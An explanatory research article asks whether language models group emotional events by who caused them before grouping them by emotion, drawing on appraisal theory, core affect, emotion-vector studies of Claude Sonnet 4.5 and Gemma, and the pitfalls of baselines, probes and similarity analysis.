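# Do language models group emotional events by who caused them before they group them by emotion?

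## The question, the psychology behind it and how emotions are read from a model

A large language model is a program trained on human writing to predict how a text continues. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to emotion concepts such as anger, fear or sadness. Psychologists have argued for decades about what underlies these concepts in people. Some hold that an emotion follows from judgements about an event, including who or what caused it. Others hold that a person first feels pleasure or displeasure and then attributes the feeling to a cause. The same question arises for language models, whose numbers researchers can inspect directly.

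Take four messages to an AI assistant:

| Source of the trouble | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| The user | "Obey me, or I will have you erased tonight." | "You are a stupid, worthless machine." |
| Circumstances | "A storm is flooding the hall where your servers stand." | "Another cancelled train, so your spare parts are late again." |

Each column heading names the emotion a person in the assistant's place would probably feel. The comparison does not depend on whether a model feels anything. The assistant is the bearer (the one who would have the emotion) in all four cases, so only the source and the emotion vary.

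If a model groups events by source, its activity for the threat should resemble its activity for the insult, and its activity for the storm should resemble its activity for the train. If it groups them by emotion, the threat should resemble the storm, and the insult should resemble the train. Its activity may also be similar for all four because they are all unpleasant, and differ greatly only for something pleasant, such as a compliment.

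### Appraisal theory: who is to blame

Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990), in *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events*, ask why the end of a relationship makes a person feel sad, angry or guilty, and why two people in the same situation can feel different things. Their answer is that people react to how they interpret an event. These interpretations are called appraisals, and they include whether the event serves or thwarts a motive, whether its outcome is certain, and whether the person has the power to do anything about it. The appraisal of agency concerns what caused the event. For the same breakup, the theory predicts sadness if the person thinks circumstances beyond anyone's control caused it, anger if they think their partner did, and guilt if they think they caused it themselves.

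Agency alone does not determine the emotion in this scheme. In Ira Roseman's 1984 version, a person who blames someone else feels dislike toward them if they feel weak and anger if they feel strong. Roseman's chart lists fear under uncertain outcomes, among the emotions that circumstances cause, and has no box for fear of another person. In *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, Ellsworth and Scherer (2003) allow fear to arise from another agent or from nature. They argue that when an attacker is the cause, whether a person feels anger or fear probably depends on how their power compares with the attacker's. On that account, the threat and the insult in the table share a source but differ in how strong the target feels.

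The best-known evidence for agency comes from a 1985 study in which the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall times they had felt particular emotions, 15 in all, and to rate how they had appraised each situation. *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) restates the result. Pleasantness accounted for the largest share of the variation across all 15 emotions, but it did little to separate the unpleasant emotions from one another. Agency did the most to separate those. Shame and guilt went with blaming oneself; anger, contempt and disgust with blaming someone else; and sadness, and to a lesser extent fear, with impersonal circumstances. An experiment that used only insults, failures and bereavements would therefore rank agency and pleasantness differently from one that also included good news.

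For their 1988 study Ellsworth and Smith turned the procedure round. They asked 240 students each to recall one experience of a prescribed kind, such as an unpleasant one for which they had felt responsible, and then to rate how strongly they had felt each of 25 emotion words on a scale from 1 to 9. Between 22 and 25 students recalled events under each heading. For the headings that concern the source, the average ratings were:

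| Who or what the student held to be the cause | Anger | Guilt | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Another person | 5.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Circumstances | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

The first two rows each average two groups, one that recalled being responsible, or someone else being responsible, and one that recalled control. Anger and guilt vary with the source as the theory predicts, even after Ellsworth and Smith adjust for the other appraisals. The evidence for sadness is weaker. It was highest for circumstances, but the difference disappeared once they adjusted for how unpleasant, important and obstructive the events had been. Fear barely varies. Knowing who caused an event therefore narrows down what people feel about it but doesn't determine it. The students also reported nearly four emotions each on average, and only 15 of the 240 reported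 just one.

Two findings from this study matter for choosing test messages. Guilt was higher among students who recalled being responsible (5.8) than among those who recalled being in control (4.2), which suggests that guilt depends more on blame than on causation alone. Anger about circumstances (5.0) was not significantly lower than anger about human agents. Ellsworth and Smith attribute this to the events students recalled, since those who described things "beyond anyone's control" still rated someone or something other than themselves as highly responsible. After statistical adjustment, anger was lower for circumstances (4.5) than for human agents (5.4), as expected. The cancelled train has the same problem because a reader can blame the railway, so a storm is a better example of an event caused by circumstances.

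Ellsworth and Smith explain why blame matters so much to anger in particular by describing what anger does. It prepares a person to remove an obstacle, and angry behaviour can intimidate another person but has no effect on the weather. The link between blame and anger varies between people, though. Ellsworth (2013), in *Appraisal Theory*, observes that some people are slow to anger at anyone who meant no harm, while others get angry at a dog or a baby that is in their way.

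Appraisal theory also addresses the order in which people judge an event, and it usually places the event's source after its pleasantness. In the usual sequence Ellsworth and Scherer describe, a person notices a change, senses very quickly whether it is pleasant, and then, especially if it is not, considers such matters as its relevance to goals and its cause. Theorists disagree about whether this order is fixed. Ellsworth adds that each appraisal already changes the emotional state, so appraisals are parts of the emotion as much as steps towards it. On this view, a person who senses that something is bad but does not yet know whose fault it is is already in an unnamed emotional state.

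### Core affect: feeling first, cause afterwards

Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, argues that emotions are built from core affect, a simpler feeling that blends how good or bad and how energised a person feels at any moment. He plots it as a point on a graph with pleasure on one axis and arousal on the other. He compares it to felt body temperature, which people can notice before they know what is making them hot.

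Core affect is not about anything. It becomes fear of a bear or anger at a colleague when the person links the change in feeling to a perceived cause, which Russell calls the Object. This link can be wrong, because people have no direct access to the real causes of their feelings. Someone in a good mood for one reason may credit the feeling to whatever is in front of them. In Russell's textbook case, Alice meets a bear in the woods. Her core affect starts to shift, perhaps before she is conscious of the bear. She attributes the shift to the bear, then assesses what it may do and how to get away. She may also notice that she is afraid. This is a further event, in which she sorts her own state into a category that her language supplies.

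Russell admits that pleasure and arousal alone cannot explain how fear, jealousy, anger and shame differ. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and agitated, so a map with only those two axes puts them close together. He explains the differences through attribution, appraisal and action rather than adding fear and anger as further basic elements. He also warns that these components overlap in time and follow no fixed order, so "feeling first, cause afterwards" describes his prototype but isn't a law. Ellsworth objects to accounts of this general type. She thinks that describing a person as aroused and negative, and leaving the rest to the situation and the person's past, explains almost nothing about what separates fear from anger or grief.

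The two camps agree more than this exchange suggests, since both place pleasantness very early in the emotional process. They disagree about the cause of the event. Appraisal theorists count it among the elements that make anger what it is, while Russell treats it as something a person attaches to a feeling that could have existed without it.

### What human text could teach a model

Both theories describe creatures with something at stake, whereas a language model learns from text. But such creatures wrote that text, and it preserves many of the regularities the theories describe. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one, so representing the customer's emotion helps a model predict the next words. Representing who is to blame should help in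 the same way. A narrator who blames her brother for a loss is likely to go on to accuse him, while one who blames herself is likely to apologise.

If appraisal theory better describes the people who wrote the text, the source should be a prominent feature of the model's activity among unpleasant events. Anger, guilt and sadness should differ largely according to who is at fault, fear should depend on the source much less, and pleasantness should still dominate once happy events are included. If core affect is the better description, the four messages above should lie close together, with neither pairing closer than the other, because all four are unpleasant and agitated. A quiet message about an old grief should lie further away, whoever caused the grief. The model might well represent the source too, but as a separate fact about the event.

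Both accounts predict that a model will sort emotions by pleasantness, so finding that it does would not favor either one. Comparing unpleasant events that are similar in intensity but differ in who or what caused them would help tell the accounts apart.

*The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, a study of emotion words in three languages, found that four dimensions are needed to capture the words' similarities and differences. In order of importance, they are pleasantness, power or control, arousal, and unpredictability. If a model learned only the meanings of emotion words, pleasantness should therefore be its most important dimension, and control should matter more than arousal. Control is related to agency but distinct from it, because a person can have little control over an event regardless of who caused it.

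### Reading an emotion from a model's activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of processing steps called layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. This list defines an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, which is why researchers speak of vectors and directions.

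Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated directions to −1 for opposite ones, and the vectors' lengths don't affect it. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (2, 2) have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Any two short English messages have a lot in common, so comparing the vectors for the four messages directly would hide the differences of interest. To avoid this, researchers usually first subtract a baseline, an average activation that contains what the texts share.

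Sofroniew and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, give a detailed recipe of this kind for one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They drew up a list of 171 emotion words, among them "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word the model itself wrote stories of about a paragraph in which a character experiences that emotion, 12 stories on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and some 205,000 in total. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations. Within each story they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged again over all the stories for one emotion, and subtracted the mean over the different emotions:

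vector for anger = average over anger stories − average over all emotions

The baseline is the average emotional story, so the anger vector captures how anger stories differ from that average and leaves out whatever all the stories share. A negative cosine similarity between two such vectors means that the two emotions differ from the average in opposing ways.

The emotion vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions along which those activations varied most (the principal components). They then removed the top components, enough to explain half of the variance, from every emotion vector. Their main findings hold without this step, which mostly reduces token-to-token noise. Unless they state otherwise, their results come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the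 model.

Such a vector can serve as a probe, a simple tool for reading a property from an activation. Projecting the activation for a new text onto the anger vector gives a score, and a high score means that the activation leans towards anger. Other probes are small classifiers that learn from labelled examples. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors on 12 user messages that evoke an emotion without naming it, measuring the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. The scores matched the intended emotions well.

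A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations as it runs and observing how its output changes. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They then added the "hostile" vector at the tokens that named certain activities, at half the strength of a typical activation. This lowered those activities' scores by 303 points on average, while the "blissful" vector raised them by 212. The vectors evidently affect the model's choices, but steering cannot show what information they contain, because it adds everything in a vector at once.

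### Why the source comes along with the emotion

The recipe specifies the topic and emotion of each story, and the model generates the plot. Angry characters usually have someone to blame. Human writing has the same bias. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) analysed a collection of event descriptions in which people who reported anger typically also held someone else responsible.

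A little algebra shows what this does to an emotion vector. Suppose that a story's activation is a plain sum: a part common to all stories, a part for the emotion, and a part *s* that is present whenever another person has caused the trouble. Let *p* be the share of anger stories with such a culprit and *q* the average share over all emotions. Averaging and subtracting then gives

vector for anger = (anger part − average emotion part) + (*p* − *q*) *s*

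If 90% of anger texts, 10% of sadness texts and 40% of all texts had a culprit (these figures are invented), the anger vector would contain +0.5 *s* and the sadness vector −0.3 *s*. The two would differ by 0.8 *s* even if the model represented anger and sadness identically in every other way. The unwanted term vanishes only when every emotion has the same share of texts with a culprit. Using the same 100 topics for each emotion is a real strength of the design, but it balances only the topics, not the culprits. The neutral transcripts are unlikely to help much either, because people presumably do each other little harm in them.

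Real activations may not be such a simple sum, and nobody has published how much each part contributes. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors probably retain some confounds from the stories. They also report which words each vector makes more likely when they apply it directly to the model's output. For "guilty", the top five include "blamed", "guilt" and "shame". We would expect "blamed" to appear if fault is part of the guilt vector, but the ordinary association between the words would also produce this result.

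The 12 test messages cannot separate emotion from who caused the event either, because they follow the pattern of appraisal theory almost exactly. In the anger message, a coworker takes credit for the user's work; in the guilt message, the user has forgotten their mother's birthday; and in the sadness message, a dog has died. A probe that detected only who was at fault could pass much of this test.

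Another of their checks holds the source constant. A user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 milligrams in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 in the other. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector responds more strongly to the larger dose, and the difference is pronounced just before the assistant's reply. The same person took the drug in both versions and only the dose differs, so a change of source cannot explain the rise. At least for fear, the vector responds to something besides who caused the event. But fear was also the emotion that depended least on the source among Ellsworth and Smith's students, and this set of tests has no comparable check for anger or guilt.

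## What "source before emotion" can mean and how to test it

The painkiller check varied the danger but kept the source the same. A test of whether a model groups events by source before emotion must vary source and emotion independently. It must also define "before", which can mean at least five things.

| Reading | What it asserts | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Activations differ more by source than by emotion | The share of the total variance that each factor explains |
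| Clustering | A method that sorts activations without seeing any labels divides them by source first | The top split of a cluster tree, or a score for how well each grouping fits |
| Similarity | Events with the same source and different emotions are more alike than events with the same emotion and different sources | The average cosine similarity of each kind of pair |
| Layer | The source becomes readable at an earlier layer than the emotion | The accuracy of a source probe and an emotion probe at every layer |
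| Causal | Changing the represented source changes the emotion, but changing the emotion leaves the source alone | Steering, or copying activations from one text into another |

The causal reading is closest to what appraisal theorists mean when they say that an emotion follows from a judgement. The variance, clustering and similarity readings are only about how activations are positioned relative to one another.

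*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) tested the similarity reading with language in place of source and meaning in place of emotion. It measured whether a Portuguese sentence lies closer to unrelated Portuguese sentences or to its own translations. Most sentences lay closer to the unrelated ones in their own language. The same test for emotional events would compare the threat's distance from the insult, which shares its source, with its distance from the storm, which shares its emotion.

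### A worked example

In a hypothetical model, the activation for an event is the sum of a source part of length 2 and an emotion part of length 1. Two sources (the user and circumstances) and three emotions (anger, fear and sadness) give six events. All five parts are at right angles to one another, so the dot product of any two different parts is 0. The dot product of a part with itself is its squared length, which is 4 for a source and 1 for an emotion. Every activation therefore has a squared length of 4 + 1 = 5.

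Two events that share only their source have a dot product of 4 and a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8. Two events that share only their emotion have a dot product of 1 and a cosine similarity of 1/5 = 0.2.

We then subtract the grand mean, the average of all six activations. The two source parts, *U* for the user and *C* for circumstances, average to ½(*U* + *C*), so subtracting the mean leaves a source part of ½(*U* − *C*) for user events and −½(*U* − *C*) for circumstance events. The squared length of *U* − *C* is 4 + 4 = 8, so the squared length of ½(*U* − *C*) is 8/4 = 2. The source therefore contributes +2 to the product of two events that share it and −2 to the product of two that don't.

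For the emotions, subtracting the average of the three parts leaves anger with ⅔ of its own part, minus ⅓ of the fear part and ⅓ of the sadness part. The squared length is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. The product of anger and fear is −2/9 − 2/9 + 1/9 = −1/3, and the other pairs give the same. Each activation now has a squared length of 2 + 2/3 = 8/3, so the similarities are:

same source, different emotion: (2 − 1/3) ÷ 8/3 = 0.625

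same emotion, different source: (−2 + 2/3) ÷ 8/3 = −0.5

Finally, suppose we subtract from each original activation the mean for its source. This removes the source part and leaves only the emotion remainder, which has a squared length of 2/3. Two events with the same source and different emotions now have a similarity of (−1/3) ÷ (2/3) = −0.5. Two events with the same emotion and different sources have a similarity of (2/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1.

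| What is subtracted | Same source, different emotion | Same emotion, different source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The grand mean | 0.625 | −0.5 |
| Each source's own mean | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The imaginary model is the same in all three rows, but the last row reverses the verdict.

### What the baseline removes

Subtracting each source's own mean makes sense for testing whether anger looks the same whoever caused it. Similarly, *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) treats a sentence's vector as a language part plus a meaning part and subtracts each language's mean so that the meaning stands out. But the subtraction removes the effect of source or language, so the result cannot show whether that effect was larger than the effect of emotion or meaning.

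A study can also do this by accident if the user causes every event in it, because the grand mean is then the source's own mean. In the worked example, anger, fear and sadness would have similarities of −0.5 and look well separated. If the researchers instead subtracted neutral text with neither a source part nor an emotion part, the similarities would be 0.8 and the emotions would look almost merged. Neither figure is evidence about the source, because the source never varied. A study of users in pain has measured how changing the baseline affects real vectors.

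Negative similarities can also mislead, because subtracting the mean can create them. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, simulated brain responses to faces and houses that had a correlation of 0.3. Subtracting the mean of the two changed the correlation to −1, as it always does with two conditions. The −0.5 in the middle row of the table likewise doesn't mean that anger at a user and anger at a storm are opposites, because with only two sources, the two must fall on opposite sides of the mean.

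Garrido and colleagues recommend skipping the subtraction in most analyses, because it can also change which pairs appear most similar. They say it may be needed when all conditions are extremely highly correlated, which is normal in language models. Reporting ordinary distances as well is an easy safeguard, since subtracting the grand mean doesn't change them. In the example, events that share a source are √2 ≈ 1.4 apart and events that share an emotion are √8 ≈ 2.8 apart, both before and after the subtraction.

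### How one reading can hold while another fails

In the worked example, source explains 2 ÷ (8/3) = 75% of the variance, so the variance and similarity readings agree. They disagree if the source part shrinks from length 2 to 1.1. When the parts are at right angles, a factor with *k* equally common categories and parts of length *L* contributes *L*²(1 − 1/*k*) to the variance. Source then contributes 1.21 × ½ ≈ 0.61 and emotion 1 × ⅔ ≈ 0.67, so emotion explains more variance, but events that share a source are still more alike than events that share an emotion (0.55 against 0.45 before any subtraction). Adding a third source of the same kind would raise source's contribution to 0.81 and put it ahead on variance too, without any change in the model.

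Clustering and variance can give different results when one emotion is unlike the rest. Suppose that the activations for anger, fear and sadness are identical, joy lies 11 units away from them, and the two sources lie 10 units apart in a perpendicular direction. Source then contributes 25 to the variance, and pleasantness, which separates one emotion in four from the others, contributes ¼ × ¾ × 121 ≈ 22.7. But a cluster tree joins the nearest groups first, so it joins the two sources at a distance of 10 before it joins joy to the unpleasant emotions at 11. Its top split is therefore between pleasant and unpleasant.

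Real models show a similar gap between what a probe can detect and what organises the activations. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, ran two collections of texts through six models: 80 that contained emotion words and 96 that conveyed an emotion only through the situation. In four of the models, the texts grouped more by collection than by emotion. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, texts from different collections had an average similarity of 0.940 if they shared an emotion and 0.938 if they didn't. Yet a probe on the same model could tell the eight emotions apart in the texts without emotion words, scoring 0.933, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeman measured grouping with silhouette scores, which compare a text's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. With eight emotions and only two collections, a text is likely to have another emotion's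 group nearby, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards grouping by collection. Comparing two sources with eight emotions would have the same bias.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found a more extreme case. At some layers of several models, a probe could not identify which of ten languages a text was in from the directions that carried 98% of the variance, but a probe on the remaining directions could, with 96–99% accuracy. A source probe could likewise succeed at an early layer even if the source explained less than 2% of the variance there.

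Evidence for the layer reading is also easy to misjudge, because a probe can peak in earlier layers just because its task is easier. Keeman's probe for whether a text was emotional at all reached its ceiling within the first 9–38% of the layers, well before the eight-way emotion probe peaked. A two-way source probe would have the same advantage over an eight-way emotion probe, so the two should have the same number of classes.

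A source probe may also succeed in the first few layers because it responds to words like "you" and "storm", not because the model has represented who did what. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) rebuilt the vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues in Google's Gemma 2 27B and found much of the same structure in the model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for words before any layer has processed them. The pleasantness axis correlated with human ratings at 0.48 in the embeddings and 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model, while the correlation for arousal rose more, from 0.18 to 0.67.

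The causal reading is independent of all the others. A model could have a large source part that no later layer uses, or a small one that determines which emotion it writes about. Patching, which copies activations from a donor text into the model's run on another text, tests for use, but a patch can carry more than the researcher intended. Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on texts without them. The success rate was 75–87.5% for the 8 pairs that shared an emotion and 100% for the 17 pairs that didn't. Keeman concludes that the patch carried a general signal of emotional importance rather than a particular emotion. The evidence for this is weak, because Keeman defines success as a shift towards the donor's emotion but explains the result as better recognition of the receiving text's own emotion, which is a different outcome when the two emotions differ. Still,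 patches meant to test the source could also carry a more general signal. A patch from a hostile message might change the emotion because it carries unpleasantness, so a patch from the same user's compliment is a necessary comparison.

### Other reasons for anger, fear and sadness to overlap

Suppose a user causes three events, one infuriating, one frightening and one sad, and the model's activations for them are very similar. The shared source could explain this, but activations for emotional texts may also be similar in general. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.88 across all pairs of eight short emotional texts. Fear and rage had a similarity of 0.90, only slightly above that average, while hope, joy and awe reached 0.92–0.93. Even love and betrayal, the most distinct pair, had a similarity of 0.82.

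#### General crowding

Activations tend to point in similar directions whatever the text is about. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that randomly chosen words in GPT-2, an early language model, had an average similarity of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Holmström and colleagues report averages between 0.86 and 0.99 for the layers they examined in 21 newer and older models. If random words average 0.99, two texts with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than chance.

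This is because activations form a compact cloud far from the origin. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the centre of GPT-2's cloud lies 379 units from the origin in the last layer, and the average word lies about 0.3 times that distance from the centre. If the words' deviations from the centre are at right angles to each other and to the line from the origin to the centre, two words will have a similarity of about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.92. In the early and middle layers the ratio is about 0.8, which gives 0.61, close to Ethayarajh's figure.

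Centring, which means subtracting the grand mean, controls for crowding. If every activation in the worked example also had a common part with a squared length of 95, at right angles to the rest, the raw similarities would rise from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.99 and 0.96. Centring removes the common part completely and restores 0.625 and −0.5. Researchers have to centre the activations rather than rescale a finished table of similarities. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, points out that rescaling the table doesn't change its rank order, so it cannot change a rank correlation between two models. Jeong recommends reporting the average similarity of some neutral sentences next to every result, and distrusting comparisons that involve a model whose average exceeds about 0.95.

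#### Shared unpleasantness

Pleasant events from the same source serve as the control. If the source produces the overlap, a user's compliment should resemble the same user's insult more than a storm does. If unpleasantness produces it, the storm should resemble the insult more.

Researchers could instead try to remove pleasantness mathematically. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) builds a direction for it by averaging joy, love, excitement and gratitude and subtracting the average of sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Researchers could project that direction out of every activation and check whether the overlap remains. But the direction, like an emotion vector, can also capture part of the source, and removing it would then understate the source's role. Using pleasant events with the same mix of sources avoids this problem.

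#### Shared wording

Threats and insults both address the reader as "you" and are often rude, so a model could group them by wording alone. Writing each event in several ways and comparing only across versions controls for this. Keeman's two collections use this control for emotion words. A probe lost 1.1% to 6.7% of its score on the texts without those words, so the words helped but were not essential. But one psychologist wrote all of those texts, and no independent panel checked them.

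Testing for the source is also difficult because a user's insult is itself the harmful act, whereas a message can only report a storm. Some paraphrases should therefore have the user report their own act in the same form as the other sources, for instance "I have set your deletion for tonight" and "A power surge has set your deletion for tonight".

#### Shared chat format

Every message to an assistant contains the same markers and often the same instructions, and these affect the activations too. Keeman's prompts began with two solved examples. At the position where Keeman recorded activations, the models attended mostly to the marker that opens the text, to punctuation and to the labels in those examples, whichever collection the text came from. An experiment can control for the effect of format by presenting neutral and pleasant events in exactly the same template as the unpleasant ones.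 Repeating the experiment with a second template, such as a short story, would show whether the result depends on the first.

Jeong's results suggest that such choices deserve attention. When Jeong changed eight details of the procedure, including the chat template, the baseline and the layer, the new pattern of similarities among emotions barely correlated with the old one (0.02 in one model and 0.03 in another). Because all eight changed at once, we can't tell how much the template contributed.

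### A fully crossed set of events

A crossed design pairs every source with every emotion equally often, so that neither can stand in for the other. Sofroniew and colleagues crossed their emotions with topics in this way, and the source would be a further factor. These invented messages to an assistant, which is the bearer throughout, show what one set might look like:

| Source | Anger | Fear | Sadness | Joy |
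|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | "You are a stupid, worthless machine." | "Obey me, or I will have you erased tonight." | "I used to love our talks. You bore me now, so goodbye." | "You are the best helper I have ever had." |
| The model itself | "You broke your own rule again and ruined your best work." | "The code you wrote last night is wiping your memory." | "You deleted the only copy of the novel you spent a year on." | "You solved the puzzle that had beaten you for months." |
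| A third party | "A rival lab has published your proof as its own." | "A hacker is inside your servers and looking for you." | "Your editor of ten years has left without a word." | "A museum has asked to exhibit your poems." |
| Circumstances | "Lightning has wiped your finished work for the third time." | "A storm is flooding the hall where your servers stand." | "The old poet who wrote to you every day died in her sleep." | "The storm has turned away, and your servers are dry." |

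Some of these cells are hard to fill. An insult usually provokes anger, so one that mainly causes sadness has to include a loss, such as the end of a friendship. The sad message then differs from the angry one in more than its emotion. Anger at oneself is hard to tell from guilt, and anger at lightning is rare.

Leaving these cells out would again tie anger to culprits and sadness to accidents. Naming the emotion in the message would fill them, but a probe could then succeed by detecting the word. It is better to have people rate every message for each emotion and for who is responsible, discard the messages that clearly don't fit their cell, and analyse the ratings instead of the intended labels. The ratings also capture mixed feelings, which were the norm among Ellsworth and Smith's students.

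Each cell needs many messages on varied topics. Keeman wrote four texts for each combination of emotion and topic and tested whether texts about the same emotion were more alike across topics than texts about different emotions. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. Keeman estimated that the tests had only a 20–40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, and that about 12 texts per combination would have been needed. With 12 messages per cell, the table above would require 192 messages, not counting paraphrases.

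### Comparing a source matrix with an emotion matrix

Representational similarity analysis, a method from brain research described in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), can test the two hypotheses against each other. Researchers first compute how dissimilar the activations are for every pair of events, for example as 1 minus the cosine similarity, and arrange the results in a matrix. They then build a model matrix of the dissimilarities each hypothesis predicts. Here the source matrix would contain 0 for pairs with the same source and 1 for all others, and the emotion matrix would do the same for emotion. Finally, they measure how closely each model matrix matches the matrix computed from the activations.

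Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's tau-a, a rank correlation, for matrices with so many tied values. It equals the number of pairs of entries that both matrices order the same way minus the number they order in opposite ways, all divided by the total number of pairs.

The six events in the worked example form 15 pairs, and there are 105 comparisons between pairs. Before any subtraction, the dissimilarity is 0.2 for the 6 pairs with the same source, 0.8 for the 3 with the same emotion and 1 for the 6 that share neither. The source matrix predicts the order of 6 × 9 = 54 comparisons, all correctly, and scores 54/105 ≈ 0.51. The emotion matrix predicts the order of 3 × 12 = 36. Of these, 18 are right and 18 are wrong, because pairs with the same source are more alike than pairs with the same emotion, so it scores 0.

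That zero is misleading, since emotion does shape the activations in this model. The two matrices also have different ceilings. The emotion matrix could score at most 36/105 ≈ 0.34, even if only emotion mattered. Fitting both matrices together in a regression avoids both problems. In that fit, sharing a source lowers the dissimilarity by 0.8 and sharing an emotion lowers it by 0.2, which is how the example was built. The regression does not correct for a bad baseline, though. Subtracting each source's own mean gives the source matrix a score of −0.17 and brings the emotion matrix to its ceiling.

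To test for significance, researchers can shuffle the labels of the events many times and count how often the shuffled labels match the model's grouping as well as the real ones do. Six events are too few for this test because they can be divided into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten. The 16 cells of the larger table can be divided into four groups of four in more than 2.6 million ways.

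Skerry and Saxe (2015), in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, used the method on a closely related question about people. In the study, 22 volunteers read 200 short stories while their brains were scanned. Each story had a character who would feel one of 20 emotions. Skerry and Saxe compared the brain activity with three matrices: one from valence and arousal, one from six basic emotions, and one from 38 features of the events, such as whether someone had caused the situation intentionally. The event-feature matrix matched best in two regions of the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in thinking about other minds, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.21. It also matched better than matrices for word frequency, reading ease, sentence complexity and emotional intensity.

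This result favours appraisal theory over a map with only valence and arousal, at least for how people understand others' emotions. It doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the 38 features also included pleasantness and the stories did not pair every emotion with every kind of cause.

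## How emotion vectors are arranged when the source is not controlled

The most detailed maps of emotion in language models come from studies that vary the emotion but let whoever writes the texts choose the source. These studies cannot compare the effects of source and emotion as a crossed design would. But if the source mattered enough, it might still appear in their results, either as one of the main directions along which emotion vectors differ or as a group of vectors for emotions with the same kind of cause.

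### The two main axes in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on their 171 emotion vectors. The method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on. The first component accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and runs from serene and reflective states to angry or playful ones.

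The researchers based these descriptions on which words lie where, so they also compared the components with human judgements. Ratings published in 1977 by the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian cover 45 of the 171 emotion words. Across these 45 words, position on the first component correlates with rated pleasure at 0.81, and position on the second correlates with rated arousal at 0.66. The second component is also less consistent than the first, because at some layers arousal falls partly on the third.

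Together the two components explain 41% of the variance among the vectors. The remaining 59% lies in other directions, some of which could involve the source.

Opposite emotions such as joy and sadness have negative cosine similarities. Subtracting the mean lowers similarities, but the effect shrinks as the number of emotions grows. In the worked example with three emotions, it produced a similarity of −0.5, but with 171 emotions of the same kind it would produce −1/170, or about −0.006. A clearly negative similarity between joy and sadness is therefore unlikely to result from subtracting the mean.

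Sofroniew and colleagues regard these results as a sanity check. They expect a simple text-embedding model to produce a similar map from the same stories, or even from the emotion words alone.

### The same axes in other models

Hollowell's replication used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. The original stories are not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same instructions. The first two components account for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, close to the figures for Claude. The correlations are 0.72 for valence (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85) and 0.67 for arousal (0.48 to 0.80), with the intervals calculated by resampling the 45 rated words. Both of Claude's correlations fall inside these intervals, so 45 words are too few to show whether the two models differ.

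Hollowell nevertheless counts only the valence axis as replicated. In the first 27 of the model's 46 layers, arousal does not consistently align with the second component, and their correlation changes sign between layers. The alignment also depends on the word list. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal no longer aligned with the second component in two out of three sets.

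This probably explains why Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, got a different result for Llama and Qwen models. According to Hollowell, they used 27 emotions and found one component that correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but none that correlated with arousal above 0.54. They recovered arousal, and with it the circle on which psychologists often plot emotions, by fitting directions to human ratings. Such a fit, like any probe, can succeed even if arousal explains little of the variance.

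*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extends the replication to six Gemma 2 models. There is a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions at each of three sizes, 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Hollowell gave all six the same stories.

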